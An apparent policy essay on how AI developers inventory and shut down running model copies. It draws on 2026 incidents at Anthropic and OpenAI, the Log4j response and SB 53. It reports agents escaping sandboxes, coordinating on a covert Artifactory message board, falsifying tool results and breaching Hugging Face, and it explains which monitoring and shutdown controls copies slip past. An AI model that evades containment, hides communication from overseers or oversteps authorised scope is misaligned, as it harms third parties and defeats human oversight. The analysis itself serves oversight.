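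It is harder to tell from the text whether the environment can reach the internet. A transcript may contain a real web address because the model visited it or because the exercise included it for realism. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts on signs like this, and only seven of them belonged to the four incidents. The tester's network log can show whether the model visited an address, because it records actual connections.

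A stop order is easier to carry out than a count. If the developer hosts every replica, it can revoke the tester's credential, and all the tester's agents lose access to the model at once, without anyone having to count them. The agent programs could still switch to another company's model. AISI's harness evidently could, since it ran the same challenge with an OpenAI model. If the tester held a copy of the weights, revoking its credential would have no effect, and the developer would have to rely on the tester to find and stop the replicas.

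After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of models it had not yet released. It resumed them with practices for organisations that test such models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API key must stay outside it. Partners should verify this before every evaluation, state in the prompt which systems are in scope, and monitor the run continuously so that a person can be alerted and the exercise ended if the model goes out of scope. The practices apply in full to partners that use their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents.

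These rules directly address the open connection. They would also make counting easier, because the API's records would capture nearly all the activity of a model with no other outside connection. But the published list has no rule that partners register each run, keep transcripts for a fixed period or hand over network logs. Without a register, Anthropic's next review could still miss a group of runs.

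### The questions from Congress

Anthropic has attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner and said it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. It also said that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly.

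In a letter of 10 August, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and other members of Congress asked Anthropic to release its logs. They wanted to know why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, what it logged and monitored, and whether Anthropic had helped design those procedures or checked Irregular's environment. They also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action and, if not, what prevented a complete accounting.

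Anthropic replied on 24 August, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He objected that Anthropic had not released the logs or explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and that nothing in the reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked again whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been only three incidents, and by 10 September the company had disclosed a fourth.

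His criticism about scope was therefore well founded. Outsiders can't tell from a statement that a company searched 141,006 runs what it left out, and in this case it had left out the earliest incident. Releasing the logs would be harder, because they contain details of the organisations that Claude broke into. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and said it was withholding the others to protect those organisations. A table of runs by month, model and partner would pose much less risk to them and would have shown what the search covered.

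Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. METR's investigation may not answer these questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it access to the company's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention Irregular's records, and Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

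## OpenAI in July 2026: shutting down every copy of one model family

In July 2026 OpenAI had to find and stop every running copy of one of its model families. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them found ways to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. On 20 July OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests, and it disclosed the link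 the next day.

The research model has had several public names. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a pre-release model, then said a week later that it was an internal prototype never intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) introduces the name Internal Model 1, or IM1, while Wijk and colleagues use HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". Only a few staff used IM1, all for research, which should have made its copies easier to trace than those of a model used across the company.

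### How investigators counted the agents

The ExploitGym runs that began on 7 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI removed some quantities from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property, so the exact number launched isn't public. The 1,200 that used the board would be 6 per cent of 20,000 agents but only 1.5 per cent of 80,000. These figures count agents, so OpenAI couldn't tell from them how many replicas of IM1 it had to shut down.

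Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, working from data that OpenAI extracted for them. The message board was part of Artifactory, an internal store from which agents fetched software packages. OpenAI's copy of that part held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of those 1.2 million were pieces of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of parts. Wijk and colleagues reassembled them and found about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Counting each of the 1.2 million entries separately would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold.

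Counting the names on the board would not have given a reliable number of agents, because the agents chose their own names. Two agents with the same task took almost the same name, and the investigators at first mistook the shared part of the names for a phase of a project. One agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had begun signing messages cryptographically to prove who they were.

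The count of 1,200 therefore comes from transcripts, one for each agent's run. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and found it in 1,074 from IM1 and 122 from Sol, 1,196 in total. The search was simple, but OpenAI supplied the results only for the investigators' third visit. Before that, the investigators had worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Those contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Anthropic's first review of its own test runs had a similar weakness, since it also searched selectively instead of working through a complete list.

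To check the larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author. Since they failed on only one of the 100, the collection very likely includes the agents that wrote more than 95 per cent of the messages.

That doesn't mean it includes 95 per cent of the agents. Suppose the collection lacked 100 agents that had each posted a single message. Together they would account for 0.16 per cent of the 63,000 messages, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 85 per cent of the time:

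(1 − 100/63,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85.

The check is therefore good evidence about the agents that posted often but weak evidence about those that posted little. The search also covered only one evaluation and two models, and the investigators could not rule out that other models contributed a little.

The figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part. The investigators had Sol read every transcript and mark the agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by looking for exposed credentials. A stricter definition would have produced a lower number. The investigators caught several mistakes by their analysis agents and expect they missed others. They had little choice but to use a model, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and they spent about $400,000 in API credits.

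Better records would have saved some of this work. The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended but not when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. In their tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The transcripts also didn't record why runs ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the board's agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents stopped them, but they don't know what. They could have looked up the cause if the launching software had recorded why each run ended.

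At least 96 transcripts also contain tool results that agents had falsified in small experiments. The investigators found no sign that the falsified results hid anything important. Still, a scheduler's record is better evidence than a transcript that a run existed, because an agent ordinarily cannot change the scheduler's record.

### What the shared credential concealed

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so an entry in Artifactory's log could have come from any of them. If each agent had used its own credential, the log might have shown which agent wrote each message. To trace an entry to an agent without separate credentials, staff would have to match its time and network address to a sandbox, then match the sandbox to a run. If any of those records were missing, they could only search the transcripts for the message itself, as the investigators did.

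Revoking the shared credential in June would also have blocked every workload that used it from getting software packages. Staff who are unsure whether a problem is serious will understandably hesitate to do that.

After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route agents had used to gain administrator access, but it did not help staff identify which agents had made a request. The agents that set up the July message board wrote to Artifactory without a credential, according to OpenAI, so staff could not tell from the log even which group they belonged to. Giving each run its own credential, set to expire when the run ended, would have let staff trace a request to a single run and cut off only that run. Even for 80,000 runs, the list of credentials would fit in a small file.

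### The signals between May and 19 July

Agents left their first known file in Artifactory on 20 April. By 12 May, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed one agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

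Agent traffic overwhelmed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an account and repositories that nobody had authorised. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which started without the old messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although others at the company had seen the board in May and June.

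OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its teams handled them. One likely reason for the missed signals is that each looked like a different kind of problem. The May observation concerned a model's behaviour, the June alert a network scan, and the July outage a failing service. In July, responders repaired the service, which was sensible given how they understood the problem, but the agents found another way to use it within two days of the evaluations resuming.

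If staff could have searched an incident register by evaluation during the July outage, they would have found the June alert, since both involved ExploitGym. They would not have found the May observation, because the agents' activity in May came from training runs. A search by shared service would have connected all three, since they all involved Artifactory. Searching by model might also have helped, because IM1 was in training while the first message board existed. Each incident entry therefore needs to list the evaluation, the checkpoint and the services involved, even if its writer thinks only one of them matters.

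Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Nobody linked it to Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that OpenAI's Artifactory address had appeared in its own investigation. Neither company could have been as confident of the link without the other's records.

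### The shutdown from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI began with the test that had produced the alert and widened its response to the model family over the following days, relying on a different list at each step.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | What it had to identify | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | ExploitGym | One evaluation, by name | The same models in other tests and in training |
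| 20 July | Six pods, 22 administrator accounts, 311 repositories | Things that agents had made or used | The models themselves |
| 23 July | All reported workloads of the model family; its weights locked | Every job that had loaded one of its checkpoints | Copies that nobody had reported |
| 25 July | Training and inference for IM1 and its derivatives | Every model made from IM1 | Derivatives with no record of their parent |
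| 29 July | One more low-traffic checkpoint | A copy missed earlier | Any other copy missed in the same way |

Responders began stopping active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere and removed it from the index of available evaluations. Because the block acts at launch, it works even if staff don't know who might start the next run. But it doesn't stop the model from running outside that evaluation, and agents had misused Artifactory in unrelated training runs as early as May.

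The figures for 20 July count pods, accounts and repositories, not agents or copies of the model. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, starts on a machine, and it usually contains one program. Agents had created the six pods and 22 administrator accounts for their own purposes, and had used the 311 repositories for messages. Removing them shut down no replica of IM1, but it was still necessary because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

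On 20 July, OpenAI also took measures that required no list of copies. It blocked outbound network access from all research sandboxes, whichever model was running in them, and required stronger isolation for every workload there. Such measures are the quickest response while nobody knows where the copies are, but they interrupt a lot of harmless work. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research has brought great cost and delays.

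By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the IM1 family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the corresponding weights. This was the first step in the sequence to require an inventory of running copies. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the number of workloads or explain how staff found them, so outsiders can't tell whether the company searched the machines or asked the teams that used the model.

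Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to IM1 and models derived from it. If every workload in the family had already shut down, only the derivatives should have been left to stop. The earlier report may have covered fewer kinds of work than its wording suggests, or the later step may have turned a one-time shutdown into a standing ban. Including training was important either way, because a reinforcement-learning run contains its own working copies of the model, as in Moonshot's system.

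OpenAI also chose where to draw the boundary of the "family", and drew it around IM1's relatives. It could have included all the models whose agents took part, but that would have covered Sol, which customers were using and which Wijk and colleagues relied on to analyse the transcripts. It could also have included every model trained while the message board was available. OpenAI reports that it began training several new research models in May and June, including IM1. The model behind the renewed administrator access on 19 July was from the same family as Astra, and the technical report does not make clear whether the shutdown covered it. To apply either of the two wider boundaries, staff would need to know which models had run in which environments and when, which a record of parentage would not show.

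### The checkpoint found on 29 July

The late discovery means that the report of 23 July was wrong by at least one checkpoint. The wider stop on 25 July also missed that checkpoint. On 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found and shut down the extra checkpoint from the same family. The public statement may have been accurate about the model it described, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the search was over.

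The technical report gives no details of who was using the checkpoint, what for, or how staff found it. Staff could have missed it in two main ways. It may have been missing from their list of stored weights, in which case nobody had locked its file and someone could have started more copies until 29 July. Or it may have been listed and locked, while a replica that already had the weights in memory kept running. The first explanation fits better with OpenAI's description of an additional checkpoint that it identified later. It is also more worrying, because it would mean that the list of stored weights was incomplete as well as the list of running copies.

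"Low-traffic" suggests why the search took so long. Staff who want to know which copies are active will naturally look at recent requests, and a copy that receives very few may not appear. Suppose a checkpoint receives an average of three requests a week, arriving at random. The chance that it receives none on a given day is

e^(−3/7) ≈ 65 per cent.

The chance falls to about 8 per cent over six days, the interval between the two reports. Watching for traffic would therefore probably have revealed such a copy, but slowly, and the order was urgent. A search of accelerator memory doesn't depend on traffic, so it would find the copy on the first day if it covered the right machines and somebody could identify the weights.

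A developer can also estimate how many copies it has missed by running two separate searches. Suppose teams report 40 running copies, a scan of the machines finds 30, and 25 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 25 = 48.

The two searches have found 45 different copies, so about three are probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if some copies are hard to find by both searches, and a forgotten checkpoint on an unregistered server may well be one. Even so, reporting "45 found, about three expected to remain" on 23 July would have been more useful than reporting that everything had shut down.

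OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the checkpoint, because someone kept looking after the first report or at least acted on new evidence. If staff had treated the matter as closed on 23 July, the company's published record would show a complete shutdown, and the checkpoint might have kept running.

Outsiders have not been able to test whether the list is now complete. The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's investigation and its remedies. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but does not say whether the list of running copies was among them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board also reviewed the remedies. They could have asked for a table of every checkpoint in the family with the dates of its last request and its shutdown. Such a table would fit on a few pages and reveal little about how the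 model works.

### What happened to the weights

OpenAI kept the family's weights instead of deleting them. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began rekeying them. Rekeying a file means encrypting it again under a new key, so people or programs with the old key can't open it. As of 26 August, the company had said that the rekeying had begun but not that it was finished.

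Moving the files to one place makes later searches simpler, since any copy found elsewhere shouldn't be there. But rekeying or moving the central file doesn't affect the local copies that machines keep for restarts, or a copy that a researcher saved in a personal folder under another name, so staff still have to search ordinary disks.

Keeping the weights preserves evidence, but OpenAI locked them down so tightly that the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not send IM1 a question. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could study what IM1 had done but could not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances. A developer that wanted to shut down a model and still investigate it fully might keep one registered copy on an isolated machine. The inventory would then need to distinguish that authorised copy from one that staff had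 missed, since both would appear in a search as the same model.

Re-enabling models also depends on lists. OpenAI says that it re-enables them one workload at a time, subject to conditions on the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review, so someone has to maintain a register of approved workloads. Staff can then compare the register with what is running to find any unapproved copies.

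### Tools for halting evaluations

In its 26 August report, OpenAI said it was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type. The tools are meant to let responders stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively" when they identify a concern. The company was also still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff didn't respond to an alert within a short time.

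These tools would have been useful on 19 July, when responders wanted to stop one evaluation everywhere. Selecting runs by evaluation could replace several hours of finding and stopping them individually. Selecting them by agent type could help if the problem came from one harness used in many tests.

The tools would have been less useful for the harder task that followed. OpenAI's description covers evaluations, while the shutdown of IM1 also covered training and other inference. The description also doesn't mention selecting by checkpoint or parent model. The technical report doesn't identify the late checkpoint as part of an evaluation, and a few researchers sending it occasional questions would not count as one. To stop every copy of a model family, the tools would need to cover all three kinds of work and use the record of which model came from which.

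Any such tool relies on the labels that jobs carry. If the launching software lets researchers leave the evaluation field blank or type any name, a halt order for "ExploitGym" will miss a run called "cyber test 3". The scheduler can prevent this by refusing to start a job unless its evaluation name comes from a fixed list. It can also read the checkpoint's identifier from the file that the job loads instead of asking the researcher for it. Both checks would annoy researchers who want to try something quickly, and they would move their work to wherever the checks were absent unless the developer applied them to small experiments as well as large ones.

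Deciding whether to stop a run can cause as much delay as the tools. On 27 June, staff had traced the activity to a particular evaluation and could presumably have ended it, but decided that this wasn't necessary. Under OpenAI's newer rule, a run stops unless a serious alert is cleared within 30 minutes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the rule covers both training runs and evaluations. If the monitor had flagged the scanning as serious enough, the June run would probably have stopped unless someone had a good explanation.

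OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the incident is an easier test than an unfamiliar one would be.

### Defining a stop by capability

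In July, OpenAI chose which models to shut down by their ancestry. Its August monitoring rule instead depends on whether a model has tools and meets a capability threshold set at Sol's level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI extended the rule to Astra's tool-using inference after deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

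A capability threshold avoids some of the problems of defining a family. It applies to any model that reaches Sol's level, even one developed separately, so staff don't need to know its parent model. In July it would also have covered Sol, which took part in the attack but was outside the family that OpenAI shut down.

However, staff have to test each checkpoint before they can apply the threshold. A model in training changes with every update, so it may be below Sol's level on Monday and above it by Thursday without anyone having tested it. The cautious solution is to apply the rule to a whole training run as soon as staff expect the model to reach the threshold. Old checkpoints are also a problem, because a developer may never have run current evaluations on them.

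Because the August rule applies only to copies with tools, it also leaves out any copy that only answers typed questions, however capable it is. That is reasonable for monitoring, since such a copy can't act on its own, but the tool condition would be a poor basis for a complete halt. A researcher could connect the same endpoint to a coding agent within minutes, and the inventory would still list a model without tools. If a stop order depends on tool use, staff have to check what each caller can do when the order is issued and keep checking while it is in force.

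## Log4j: what it takes to find every copy of one piece of software

In December 2021, organisations all over the world that used Log4j had to find their copies and upgrade them, because a newly published flaw let outsiders take control of machines that ran it. Log4j is a small, free library, meaning ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, and it records what a Java program is doing. Anyone could download it, whereas only OpenAI held the model whose copies it was looking for in July 2026.

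The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the Board to study major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

### Why nobody had a list

Volunteers maintain Log4j with support from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. As is usual with free software, neither the volunteers nor Apache knew who used it, and nobody had a list of the programs that contained it. People downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of copies, because one organisation may download the same file every time it rebuilds a program, or download it once and copy it to a thousand machines.

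An organisation couldn't easily make its own list either. Suppose a company buys a payroll system built around a reporting tool that uses Log4j. The company's purchase records list only the payroll system. Log4j is on the company's server, inside the reporting tool's package, which is inside the payroll system's package. The Board found that this kind of nesting made Log4j hard to identify with common scanning methods, and that people who ran the finished systems often didn't know it was there.

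The company in this example would have to ask its supplier, who might have to ask the maker of the reporting tool. Many organisations depended on suppliers to learn whether a product was affected and to get a fixed version. Some still had doubts after their suppliers reported fixing the problem, because so many of the programs relied on one another.

The version that teams needed to install also kept changing. Apache released a corrected version on 10 December, but researchers kept finding further flaws, and Apache had released three more upgrades by 28 December. Teams could look up which machines needed attention again if they had recorded the exact version on each one, but had to repeat the search if they had only written "upgraded".

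### Time and labour

On 17 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies' networks, gave those agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its networks, equivalent to more than 16 people working full time for a year. The search took only part of that time, since the total covers the whole response, including upgrades.

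The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had established ways to track their equipment and software. The Board found that few organisations could respond this well, or as fast as the incident required. Much of the emergency work therefore probably went into making a list that could have existed beforehand. Work on Log4j often lasted weeks or months and delayed other tasks, including fixing other flaws.

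Seven months later, in July 2022, the search was still incomplete. Many organisations had not upgraded all their copies, and the Board expected vulnerable ones to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also advised organisations to guard against bringing old versions back, which can easily happen when, for example, somebody restores a server from a backup made before the upgrade.

### Ways of looking

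In October 2022, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* made regular searches compulsory for civilian agencies. It distinguishes asset discovery, which identifies the machines on a network and their addresses, from vulnerability enumeration, which examines those machines for outdated software, missing updates and wrong settings. A search for Log4j needs both, because a complete list of machines doesn't show which libraries are on them.

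A network scan is the simplest form of asset discovery. A program sends messages to every address in a range and records which ones respond, usually without logging in. It misses machines that are switched off or set to ignore such messages. Staff can find some of these by watching network traffic, since a machine that ignores a scan may still communicate with others. They can also search existing logs or, for rented machines, get a list from the cloud provider's control system.

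To see what is on a machine, the scanner has to log in to it or a client program has to run on it permanently. A client can search nested packages for a library by name, and it can examine a laptop that is away from the office. But it covers only the machines where somebody has installed it, and a forgotten server is less likely than most to have one. Comparing the clients' reports with a network scan shows which machines have no client.

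A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a supplier's list of everything inside a program. In theory, a buyer could search all its SBOMs for "Log4j" and identify the affected programs in minutes, avoiding much of this work. The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies. Suppliers described components inconsistently and left out version numbers, which made automatic searches difficult. On 13 December, CISA published a list of affected products, which outside researchers helped to extend. A buyer could check its products against the list, but still had to know which products it had and where they were.

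Emergency repairs could also make later searches less accurate. Some engineers deleted the faulty part of Log4j instead of upgrading it. A copy repaired this way keeps its old version number, so a search by version will still report it as vulnerable. Others disconnected machines until they could upgrade them, and network scans can't find those machines while they are offline.

The directive set these intervals, which agencies had to meet from 3 April 2023:

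| Activity | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Automated discovery of machines | Every 7 days |
| Starting a search of those machines for vulnerabilities | Every 14 days |
| Updating the scanner's list of known flaws | Within 24 hours of the supplier's update |
| Starting to send results to the agency's dashboard | Within 72 hours |
| Starting a special search at CISA's request | Within 72 hours, with available results in 7 days |

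Most of these are deadlines for starting, because CISA accepted that a large agency might need more than 14 days to examine every machine. It also wanted agencies to track what share of their machines each search covered. This is sensible, since an agency could otherwise meet every deadline while scanning the same four-fifths of its network each week.

### What auditors found

Several audits since then show how complete the resulting inventories are. Most come from an agency's office of inspector general (OIG), its internal watchdog. Each auditor counted something different, so the results don't combine into one figure.

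EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's registry of applications omitted 13 systems that appeared in another of the agency's tools. Its software records contained 1,543 installations with no matching purchase and 128 purchases with no matching installation. The software tool found installed programs automatically, so the EPA had much of the information but had failed to match it. The auditors still rated the agency's security programme effective overall, at level 4 of 5, but rated its inventory of systems at only level 2.

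TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported that a vulnerability scan of one IRS platform found equipment in live use that was missing from the platform's inventory. The number of missing items is redacted in the published version. Without the scan to compare it with, the inventory would have looked complete.

The IRS has also had the opposite problem, with equipment on its list that it couldn't find. MeriTalk reports on an August 2026 audit of more than 32,000 devices assigned to employees who left between April and July 2025. The IRS had listed 1,308 of the devices as unreturned in November 2025, and by April 2026 it had not located 594 of those, just under 2 per cent of all the devices audited.

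Other agencies had lists that were hard to use. In Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department’s Enterprise Cybersecurity* (2024), auditors tried to match the Department of Commerce's machines to the information systems they belonged to. Only 69 of 303 systems (23 per cent) had any machines linked to them, including only 5 of the 32 systems where a failure would do the most damage. The machines in the remaining systems may well have been on the list, but staff ordered to shut down one of those systems could not have used the list to find its machines.

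Software changes can also delay work on an inventory or leave it out of date. OPM OIG (2025) reports that the Office of Personnel Management was still developing its software inventory in November 2025 and had not finished documenting how to maintain it because it had cancelled its registry project. FedScoop reports that Small Business Administration officials blamed out-of-date inventories on a move to a new management system.

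CISA runs a programme that supplies these agencies with scanners and dashboards. CyberScoop's *F5 vulnerability highlights weak points in DHS’s CDM program* quotes the claim that it lets them inventory their networks "quickly and comprehensively". There is better evidence that the programme is quick than that it is comprehensive. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, 14 of 23 agencies agreed that the programme had improved their response to incidents. But seven had to correct errors in its data by hand, and CISA had not yet issued updated guidance on listing cloud equipment.

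### Estimating what two searches missed

The EPA's auditors compared two lists and found 13 systems that were on only one. If staff also know how many items are on both lists, they can estimate how many are on neither by using the two-search method introduced in the discussion of OpenAI's shutdown. The numbers in the rest of this discussion are invented.

Suppose a developer scans its accelerators' memory and finds 400 replicas. A separate search of network traffic finds 300, and 240 appear in both results. The second search found 60 per cent of the first search's replicas, so if the searches are independent, its 300 should be about 60 per cent of the total:

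400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

Together the searches found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different replicas, so about 40 remain unseen. Chance affects the result, and the usual approximation for its standard error is

√(400 × 300 × 160 × 60 / 240³) ≈ 9,

where 160 and 60 are the numbers that only the first and only the second search found. Allowing two standard errors either way, the number unseen is probably between about 22 and 58.

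The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same copies. For example, if both start from the same register of machines, the estimate will be 500 whether unregistered servers hold no copies or a thousand.

The estimate can also be far too low when both searches can reach every copy but find the same ones difficult. Suppose there are 300 replicas on registered servers, where each search finds 90 per cent, and 200 elsewhere, where each finds only 10 per cent:

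| | Registered servers | Elsewhere | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas that exist | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Found by the first search | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Found by the second search | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Found by both | 243 | 2 | 245 |
| Found by neither | 3 | 162 | 165 |
| Estimated total | 300 | 200 | 343 |

Staff who used only the combined figures would estimate a total of 343 replicas. Having found 335, they would think about eight were missing, when in fact 165 were. The searches find mostly the same replicas because both are good at finding the easy copies, and this overlap makes the list look more complete than it is.

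Calculating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the second group's estimate depends on only two replicas that both searches found. With one such replica, the estimate would have been 400 instead of 200, and with three it would have been 133. Staff in this position know that many copies are probably missing, but not how many. They would learn more from a better search of the unregistered machines than from further calculation.

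Poor matching causes errors in the other direction. In 2020, GAO found that one agency's tools gave at least two identifiers to about 40 per cent of the hardware on its network, so the same machine could appear twice. Suppose that in the first example staff fail to recognise 48 of the 240 shared replicas because the two searches label them differently. They would count only 192 matches, and the estimate would rise to

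400 × 300 / 192 = 625.

They would also believe they had found 508 different replicas, so they would look for another 117 when only about 40 were missing. The same error occurs if some replicas shut down and others start between the two searches. Both searches should therefore cover the same moment and record the same fixed identifier for each replica.

### Log4j compared with a frontier model

An AI developer has several advantages over the organisations that searched for Log4j. It owns the model, so it can lock the weights and stop anyone from loading another copy from that file. Apache could publish a corrected version of Log4j but couldn't withdraw the old ones. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, whereas the Log4j library takes up a couple of megabytes and could be on almost any computer. A running model also occupies expensive chips, and the finance department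 knows roughly how many the company has, while a copy of Log4j adds nothing noticeable to a machine's workload or electricity bill.

The 33,000 hours are therefore a poor estimate of how long a developer would need. The developer with 12,000 accelerators in the earlier example would have 1,500 servers to examine, and would only need to check whether each has a large model in memory. A careful team could probably do that in days.

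These advantages apply mainly to full-sized models whose weights have stayed inside the company. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral publish weights for anyone to download, which leaves them in much the same position as Apache, with no list of who runs the model. Small distilled models also lack the advantage of size.

Time works against the developer. A vulnerable copy of Log4j that stays on a server for a year is there for 52 weekly scans, so a scan that misses it once has many more chances. An agent that runs for 20 minutes has only a

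20 / 10,080 ≈ 0.2 per cent

chance of running at the moment of a weekly scan, since a week has 10,080 minutes. At the rate of 1,500 new agents a minute used earlier as an illustration, about 6.5 million would start in the 72 hours that CISA allows an agency to begin a special search. Periodic scans suit stored checkpoints and long-running replicas, but agents need the continuous record described earlier.

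Model versions also change much faster than Log4j's did. Four upgrades of Log4j in less than three weeks contributed to what the Board called "patching fatigue". The training run described earlier updates its weights every 20 minutes, which produces 72 versions a day. Anyone who found a copy of Log4j could use its public version number to look up whether it was affected, but the versions inside a training run have only the labels the developer gives them.

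CISA's rules would leave large gaps if a developer copied them. They exclude short-lived items such as containers, which are isolated packages that let many programs share one machine, and they exclude online services that other companies manage. Those exclusions are reasonable for a weekly list of government equipment, but developers commonly run replicas and agents in containers, and contractors and outside testers often work through other companies' platforms. A developer that followed the rules could list every server and still not know which models or agents were running on them.

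The two searches are alike in other ways. After a Log4j file is replaced, a program that has already loaded the old version keeps using it until somebody restarts the program. Similarly, locking a checkpoint doesn't stop a replica that is already in memory. Rarely used copies are the easiest to overlook in both cases, as OpenAI's late discovery of a low-traffic checkpoint suggests. A developer whose model runs on a partner's cluster depends on the partner's records, much as software buyers depended on their suppliers in 2021. The developer can reduce this dependence by agreeing beforehand which records the partner will keep and how quickly it will hand them over.

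## California's SB 53 and other rules on recording internal use

CISA has ordered US civilian agencies to search their networks for machines every seven days. AI developers face no comparable order to search for running models. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have rules about the risks of internal use, but a developer could comply with most of them without knowing how many copies of a model it is running.

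### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

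The framework has to explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". A developer can describe all of this without listing its running copies. The law also doesn't define "extensively". On 29 July 2026, OpenAI found a low-traffic checkpoint from a model family that staff had reported shut down. Its use would probably not count as extensive.

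Every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The law sets no minimum content for the summary, so a developer could truthfully describe its tests of the newest model and leave out 40 replicas of an older one that it had never assessed. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public can't check them for omissions.

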